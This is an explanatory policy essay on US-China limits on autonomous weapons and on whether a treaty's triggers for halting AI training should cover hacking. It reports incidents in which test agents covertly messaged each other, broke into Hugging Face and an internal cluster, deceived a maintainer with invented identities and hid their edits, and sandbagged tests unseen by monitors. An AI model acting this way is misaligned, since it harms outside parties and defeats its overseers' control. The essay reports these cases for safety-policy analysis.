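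## Autonomous weapons and the limits both states have accepted

The United States and China both say that humans should control weapons that use AI, which is more than either has offered on its own hacking or propaganda. Both are spending heavily on weapons that choose their own targets, and the limits they have accepted so far leave them free to build most of what they want.

### What the two armed forces want

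A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the drone can recognise a tank and steer itself for the last few hundred metres, it can still hit the tank after the link is jammed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Autonomy also lets one soldier direct many machines.

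In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The program had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, and a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget and more than $50 billion for the new group alone in 2027, though Congress decides the final amounts.

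China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and armed robot dogs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026 state television showed a system that it said let one soldier control more than 200 drones. Such displays are meant to impress, so they are poor evidence of what works in combat, but they leave little doubt about what the army is trying to build.

Armies use fewer weapons that choose their own targets than the budgets might suggest. Even activists who want a ban say armies have used such drones only in some instances and have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot for most of the flight.

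### What the American rule allows

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

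Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a ship or base against sudden attack while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is the department's own policy, and the department can change it without approval from Congress or China.

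### What China would ban

China has told the United Nations since 2018 that it favours some kind of ban, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) explains which weapons it has in mind. It would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
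3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that meet all five parts of the test. A drone that hunts for tanks and kills their crews without human approval would not be banned if it attacked only tanks, or if an operator could call it back. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University points out that the ban would leave out many of the weapons China is developing. He finds that Beijing kept the five-part test through the 2025 talks.

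Probably no commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it might attack the army that launched it. China's proposed ban therefore passes the mutual-fear test. The last characteristic is close to loss of control, which the scientists' list already includes. Washington could easily accept such a narrow ban too, and it would hardly affect what either country builds.

The other half of the Chinese proposal is more demanding. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Armies want drones that guide themselves mainly because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and nobody can suspend a drone that has lost that link. Such a drone fits neither of China's categories. Beijing would let each country choose its own measures for the weapons it regulates, so the Chinese army would presumably decide for itself how to treat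 these drones.

Beijing says it would support a binding treaty once conditions are ripe. Mako explains that this means after countries agree on definitions and scope. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted in November, asks for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". It also calls the UN convention where these talks take place the most appropriate forum. Any member of that convention can block a decision.

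### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the US government had to decide whether to accept a limit on autonomous weapons set by Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

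Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and thought fully autonomous ones might become vital too. But he said today's AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon and Anthropic appeared to agree about the weapons but disagree over whether a company could forbid them. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to replace them, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. American forces attacked Iran the next day, using Claude to help analyse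 intelligence and select targets, according to newspaper reports.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order. Under the contract, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the limit by rewriting the directive.

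OpenAI's technical condition may be a stronger limit. The models run only in data centres, under the company's own safeguards, and the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot consult the model, but it could still carry out a plan the model helped write before launch.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply chain designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether a supplier may forbid a lawful military use. By then the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the dispute. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for AI on its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft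 and others, but not with Anthropic.

This is good evidence that a government may refuse a binding limit even on something it says it does not want to do. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because Anthropic's terms would have restricted the American armed forces and given them nothing in return, whereas a treaty would also restrict China's.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

The best evidence against trimming came nine months later, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He then qualified this, saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Lawder and Chiacu reported.

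These versions of the rule differ a great deal. Suppose an officer orders 200 drones to destroy an air defence site, and the drones choose which vehicles and soldiers to hit. The attack breaks the rule if humans must take part in every military decision, but not if a human only has to launch the operation. A single armed drone firing on a patrol boat in the South China Sea is not a major operation, though it might lead to one.

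Human involvement can also mean very little. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays media reports, cited by the Guardian, that the US military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour during the war with Iran. If ten officers shared that work, each would have 36 seconds per decision and would probably approve almost everything the software proposed.

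In the Chinese account, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, Xi wanted the two countries to communicate, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account did not mention weapons or military decisions. Xi's words could include them, but they could equally express a fear that an AI system will escape its operators' control.

According to Bot Mutiny, American diplomats told a UN conference in Geneva that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. This gives Bessent's version some support, but both accounts of the meeting come from the US government. Bessent's preview of the Shenzhen agenda, as reported in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), does not include military decisions, so officials may have done little preparation on them.

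*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding has no public text, and nobody has defined "major" or "involved" or proposed a way to check compliance. Checking would be difficult because an observer watching a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight.

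The understanding has a precedent in the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. If Bessent described it correctly, it goes further than that statement because it also covers conventional forces, where Chris McGuire, the former White House official, expected neither country to give up an advantage. But his prediction has not really been tested, because both armies can still build everything they have planned, which may be why the presidents agreed to the limit.

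### The UN talks

The American position in Geneva was an early sign of how far the understanding would go. Countries were meeting there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the convention to move to treaty negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China did not vote against the resolution, and it had abstained on a similar one a year earlier.

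In Geneva, the convention's consensus rule mattered more than the size of the majority. The draft before the conference called for countries to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters gave way through the last night. The protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By 3.30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Countries will now spend two more years working on a text that may not be binding.

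Løvold says the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the draft, but diplomats quoted by the Guardian blamed Russian stalling and said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. Either way, the United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty in the same week that its president, by Bessent's account, had agreed to the principle behind one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny.

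China, by contrast, was willing to accept a new protocol. This is mildly encouraging, but Beijing risked little by supporting negotiations, because it could insist on its own narrow definition and veto anything wider. It also knew that Russia and the United States would probably object first.

A deal between the United States and China would not need Russia's consent. But Russia could keep building autonomous weapons that the other two had agreed not to build, and American allies in Europe would have to face them.

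### Whether a training halt would reach these weapons

A trigger for any AI that can select and attack targets would fire on the day the treaty took effect. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives at any radar that switches on, and China bought some in the 1990s. Neither weapon depends on a large AI model, so a halt on frontier training would not affect either.

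Newer drones use machine learning, but mostly on a small scale. Bondar found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips aboard the drone. A drone has little power to spare and cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

A rough calculation with invented but plausible figures shows how small such training is. Suppose an image-recognition network performs 10¹⁰ operations to examine a picture, and training takes three times as many. Showing it 100,000 pictures 500 times each takes

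3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵ × 500 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One Nvidia H100 chip, running at half its peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic standard in training, could do this in about 50 minutes. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission, more than 6,000 times as many as this would take. An army could therefore keep improving its drones' computer vision even under that treaty, which is far stricter than a conditional halt.

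Large models matter more for command. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's part in one entry was limited to turning spoken orders into instructions for the machines. In China, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle in February 2025 that used the language model DeepSeek. Reuters later found Chinese tenders and patents that proposed similar uses. A halt would slow this work, though armies could continue it with the models they already have.

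It would be hard to write a battlefield trigger for these command systems. The skills they need, such as understanding orders and planning a sequence of steps, are also useful to a delivery company, so inspectors who found them in a new model would have no reason to think it was a weapon. The model becomes a weapon when a military connects it to a drone, which usually happens after training and inside a military network that inspectors cannot see.

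Better frontier models would probably lead to better drones, because large models can help make small ones by labelling pictures, writing control software and running simulated battles. This is a reason to keep military autonomy as a trigger, but it applies to almost every technology that uses software. A halt might also delay something useful, because a more capable model may be better at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier.

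A halt agreement would therefore lose little by leaving autonomous weapons off its list of triggers. The Beijing list never included them, and stopping frontier training would be a slow and indirect way to control them. The weapons would still be dangerous, but rules on how armed forces use them would address that danger more directly. In 2014 the two countries' defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They could extend these rules to uncrewed armed vehicles and specify which ones may fire only after a person approves the shot.

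## What a shortened list would fail to catch

Dropping autonomous weapons from the list would weaken a halt agreement only a little, because frontier training has little to do with them. Leaving out hacking would be more serious, because criminals and armies can do great damage with it and an AI system would need it to escape its operators.

We can measure the loss from shortening the list by safety coverage, the set of routes to catastrophe on which at least one trigger would fire before the harm. Removing a trigger reduces coverage only if some route has no other trigger that would fire in time.

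### Six routes and the triggers on each

The full list in the table combines the five Beijing items with one on persuasion of the public, which the scientists did not write but negotiators might add. The table is based on the assumption that negotiators would put this item ahead of the deception item, which covers only lies about the other items.

| Route to catastrophe | Full list | Without cyber | Without cyber and persuasion |
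|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that spreads and gathers resources | Replication, power seeking, cyber, persuasion, deception | Replication, power seeking, persuasion, deception | Replication, power seeking, deception |
| Runaway automated AI research | Self-improvement, deception | Self-improvement, deception | Self-improvement, deception |
| Terrorist use of biology | Weapons, deception | Weapons, deception | Weapons, deception |
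| Criminal attack on infrastructure | Cyber, deception | None | None |
| State attack on infrastructure | Cyber, deception | None | None |
| Mass manipulation | Persuasion, deception | Persuasion, deception | None |

Deleting the cyber item would leave both infrastructure routes without any triggers. They would lose two at once, because the deception item would no longer cover lies about hacking. Deleting the persuasion item would remove the triggers for mass manipulation. The route in which an AI spreads by itself would lose only backup triggers, and the routes through biology and automated research would lose none.

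The table counts all triggers equally, but some are weak. A government that trains a hacking model in secret will not report its test results, so even the full list covers state attacks poorly. Dropping the mass manipulation trigger loses less than it seems to, because propagandists can make small existing models almost as persuasive as large ones. The self-improvement trigger exempts research that humans approve, so a company that deliberately had its AI build the next one would not meet a trigger on any of the three lists.

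The serious loss from dropping cyberattack from the list would be coverage of criminal attacks, because companies train the models that criminals would steal or misuse, and inspectors could test those models. A reworded item would still cover these attacks if it barred criminals from obtaining such a model, but not if it applied only to attacks that no human had ordered, since criminals order their attacks. A general cap on computing power would restore some coverage of every route to an attack without mentioning hacking, but both governments would have to give up much more.

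### Why an escaping system needs to hack

A developer keeps a new model on its own machines, behind controls that limit what the model can reach. To spread, the model would have to get past those controls, use other people's permissions, find computers powerful enough to run it and avoid detection. Skill at hacking helps with all of this, and a model without it would need a person to let it out.

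A hacking test measures how much a misbehaving system could do, while tests for power seeking and deception measure how likely it is to misbehave. The hacking result is also easier to interpret, because a model either breaks into the target or fails to. To judge a model's aims, inspectors have to rely on behavior that may change when it detects the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but on 26 May one of them got onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with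 an outage of the store in early July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted their hacking tests.

One of those tests contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere, pooling what they found and dividing up the work. Between 10 and 12 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they took more credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

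Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the marking software would check how they had got it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describing it as the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

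The cyber item on the Beijing list fits best, since the agents attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Power seeking is arguable. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group, and an inspector could call that either gathering power or cheating on a test. The replication item would probably not have applied, because OpenAI's account is about stolen credentials and test answers rather than a model copying itself. The agents used channels their designers had not approved, but that does not amount to consistently misleading the designers about what the agents could do.

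A cyber trigger might have fired too late as well. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage, and copies of Sol joined in. OpenAI had rated Sol's hacking ability High, one level below the top rating, Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. That is close to the Beijing line, so a trigger set there would not have fired for Sol. The internal model carried out its attack during the test that should have revealed the danger.

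### The pauses that followed

OpenAI then paused some of its own training, much as a halt agreement would require. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in and early evidence, found on 7 August, that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level.

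Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may also be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The best-documented case of a capability finding slowing frontier training therefore concerns cyberattack, the trigger that advocates of a shorter list would remove.

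Training didn't slow for long. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first suspecting that it was Critical.

It is less clear whether Anthropic paused. The Center for American Progress says both companies did, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two accounts may describe different weeks.

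### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. It ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

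Most of the 19 came from a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

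The agent deceived strangers without being asked to, but the Beijing item on deception covers only deception of designers and regulators. The replication item would also have been hard to apply, because no agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment. Without the cyber item, the incident might have crossed no line unless inspectors stretched the definition of power seeking to cover a few fake accounts.

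The conditions of the test encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. When AISI published its report, it could not yet tell to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional.

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. It reported three on 30 July (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and its later assessment covers four. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review identified only the same four incidents as serious.

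All of these incidents happened during hacking tests, most of them with safeguards off, so they are poor evidence of how often AI would do this in ordinary use, but better evidence of why hacking skill matters. Models have cheated on hard tests for years, usually by finding the answers in a file they should not have opened. A model that can hack may end up attacking another company while looking for the answers.

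Another government could also mistake such an accident for a deliberate attack, for example if OpenAI's agents had searched for answers on a Chinese power company's network. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face attack. Defenders use these skills too, which is one drawback of a trigger that would stop models from acquiring them.

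### How often the remaining tests would miss

Suppose that a system really is dangerous and that inspectors test it in three ways. The replication test catches such a system 60% of the time, the hacking test 50% and the deception test 30%. These figures are invented. If the tests fail independently, all three miss with probability

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Without the hacking test, the share of dangerous systems that get through is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Removing this one test of middling quality doubles the number missed, from 14 in 100 to 28.

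As with repeated checks for deception, real tests probably don't fail independently. Suppose that 30% of dangerous systems hide well enough to pass everything, while each test still catches the same share of systems overall. The tests must then catch more of the systems that don't hide, about 86%, 71% and 43% of them. The share that escapes all three becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × (0.143 × 0.286 × 0.571) ≈ 0.32,

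and without the hacking test it is 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.143 × 0.571) ≈ 0.36. In the extreme case, the two weaker tests catch nothing that the replication test misses, and 40% of systems escape whether or not anyone tests for hacking.

| How the tests fail | Missed by all three tests | Missed without the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14% | 28% |
| 30% of dangerous systems evade every test | 32% | 36% |
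| The weaker tests add nothing to the best one | 40% | 40% |

The more the tests fail together, the less the hacking test contributes, which gives some support to those who want to shorten the list. But shared failures also make the whole list much less reliable than it looked.

The hacking test would be more valuable if it often caught systems that the other two miss. If it caught 80% of those, the full set would miss only 0.28 × 0.2, or about 6%, and deleting the hacking test would raise that to 28%. This might happen with a model that passes every test of conduct but is also very good at hacking.

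There is some evidence for shared failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. It was also less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in the reasoning that the monitors read. Because the testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, this shows that a model can hide its abilities, but not how many models would try without being told to.

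### Whether the triggers would fire together

People who favor a shorter list have a good reply to these objections. The same training improves almost everything a model does, and Anthropic said that Mythos learned to hack as a by-product of getting better at coding and reasoning. A model that can shut down a power grid may therefore also be able to copy itself or run its own research. If so, another trigger would fire at about the same time, and removing cyberattack from the list would barely delay the halt.

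If AI capabilities tend to improve together, a model that improves sharply at hacking should improve sharply elsewhere. Astra's gains over Sol fit that pattern only in part. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra scored about the same as Sol on one test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on another (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra did better at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol. On OpenAI's own test of predicting which variants of a virus's shell would assemble properly, the two models did equally well. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI suspects that some of its older biology tests have become too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

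Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, but it behaved better in a test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the break-in. OpenAI watched whether each model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

If the triggers covered only conduct, Astra would have seemed less alarming than Sol. That would be misleading about the risk of criminal misuse, because someone who steals a model can retrain it to remove the good behaviour and keep the skill. Supporters of a shorter list can argue that the ranking is right for the risk of escape, since a system that stays within its limits is less likely to escape. OpenAI also warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what results about its conduct can show.

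The order in which OpenAI has reported crossing its own thresholds is a second check. It began treating models as High in biology in July 2025, and in hacking in February 2026. The ratings since then are:

| Model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
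| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

The November ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The self-improvement rating reached High nine months after the hacking rating did, and eleven weeks after OpenAI confirmed that Astra's hacking was Critical. Those gaps are very short by the standards of treaties, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during the nine months, and a criminal attack on a power grid could have too. GPT-6.2 Sol also shows that a model can have the top rating for hacking without reaching High in self-improvement.

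This record comes from one company, which set each threshold itself, so the order partly reflects its own definitions. OpenAI also does not rate replication or power seeking, the main triggers on a shortened list, on this scale, so their timing is unknown. The self-improvement rating cannot replace them, because the Beijing item permits self-improvement that humans approve.

This evidence suggests that capabilities rise together, but only loosely. If the cyber trigger were left off the list, the remaining triggers might well be met within a year or two of when it would have been. They might not be met within a few months, and OpenAI took less than a month to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it.

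### A trigger that fires and is ignored

An early trigger only helps if governments act on it. A cyber trigger set at OpenAI's Critical level would have fired by 1 September 2026. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and two more models with the same rating in November, and neither the US nor China ordered a halt. Neither had promised to, but a treaty would have had to overcome the same reluctance.

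The miss rates can be used to estimate how much government reluctance would cancel the benefit of the full list. The chance of a halt is the chance that a trigger fires multiplied by the chance that governments obey it. If the tests are independent, the full list catches 86% of dangerous systems and the short one 72%. If governments would obey the short list 60% of the time, it would stop 0.72 × 0.6, or about 43%, of dangerous systems. The full list would match that if governments obeyed it about 50% of the time. The full list therefore does better as long as including hacking reduces the obedience rate by less than about a sixth of its value.

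If 30% of dangerous systems evade every test, the full list catches 68% of all dangerous systems and the short list catches 64%. The short list then does better if governments obey the full list just 6% less often. Shortening the list could be safer for an AI that escapes by itself, if the tests tend to fail together and governments really would balk at a hacking trigger. The short list has no trigger for a criminal attack on infrastructure, so greater obedience would not help there.

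Deleting the cyber item would not prevent early alarms either. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the company applies the rating as a precaution. That threshold is not far from the Beijing line on weapons, which those who want a shorter list would keep. If the weapons item were carelessly drafted, it could be triggered on the first day of a treaty, even with the cyber item removed.

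Negotiators could also leave hacking on the list as a warning sign that requires a developer to take precautions and run more tests, without halting training. OpenAI's response to Astra is a rough model. It isolated the training systems more strictly, encrypted the model's files, and required new versions to pass behavioral tests before staff could use them widely. A treaty that required the same of every developer in both countries would preserve much of the early warning about an escaping system and make theft by criminals harder. It would also require more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about a fifth as much as the work being monitored.
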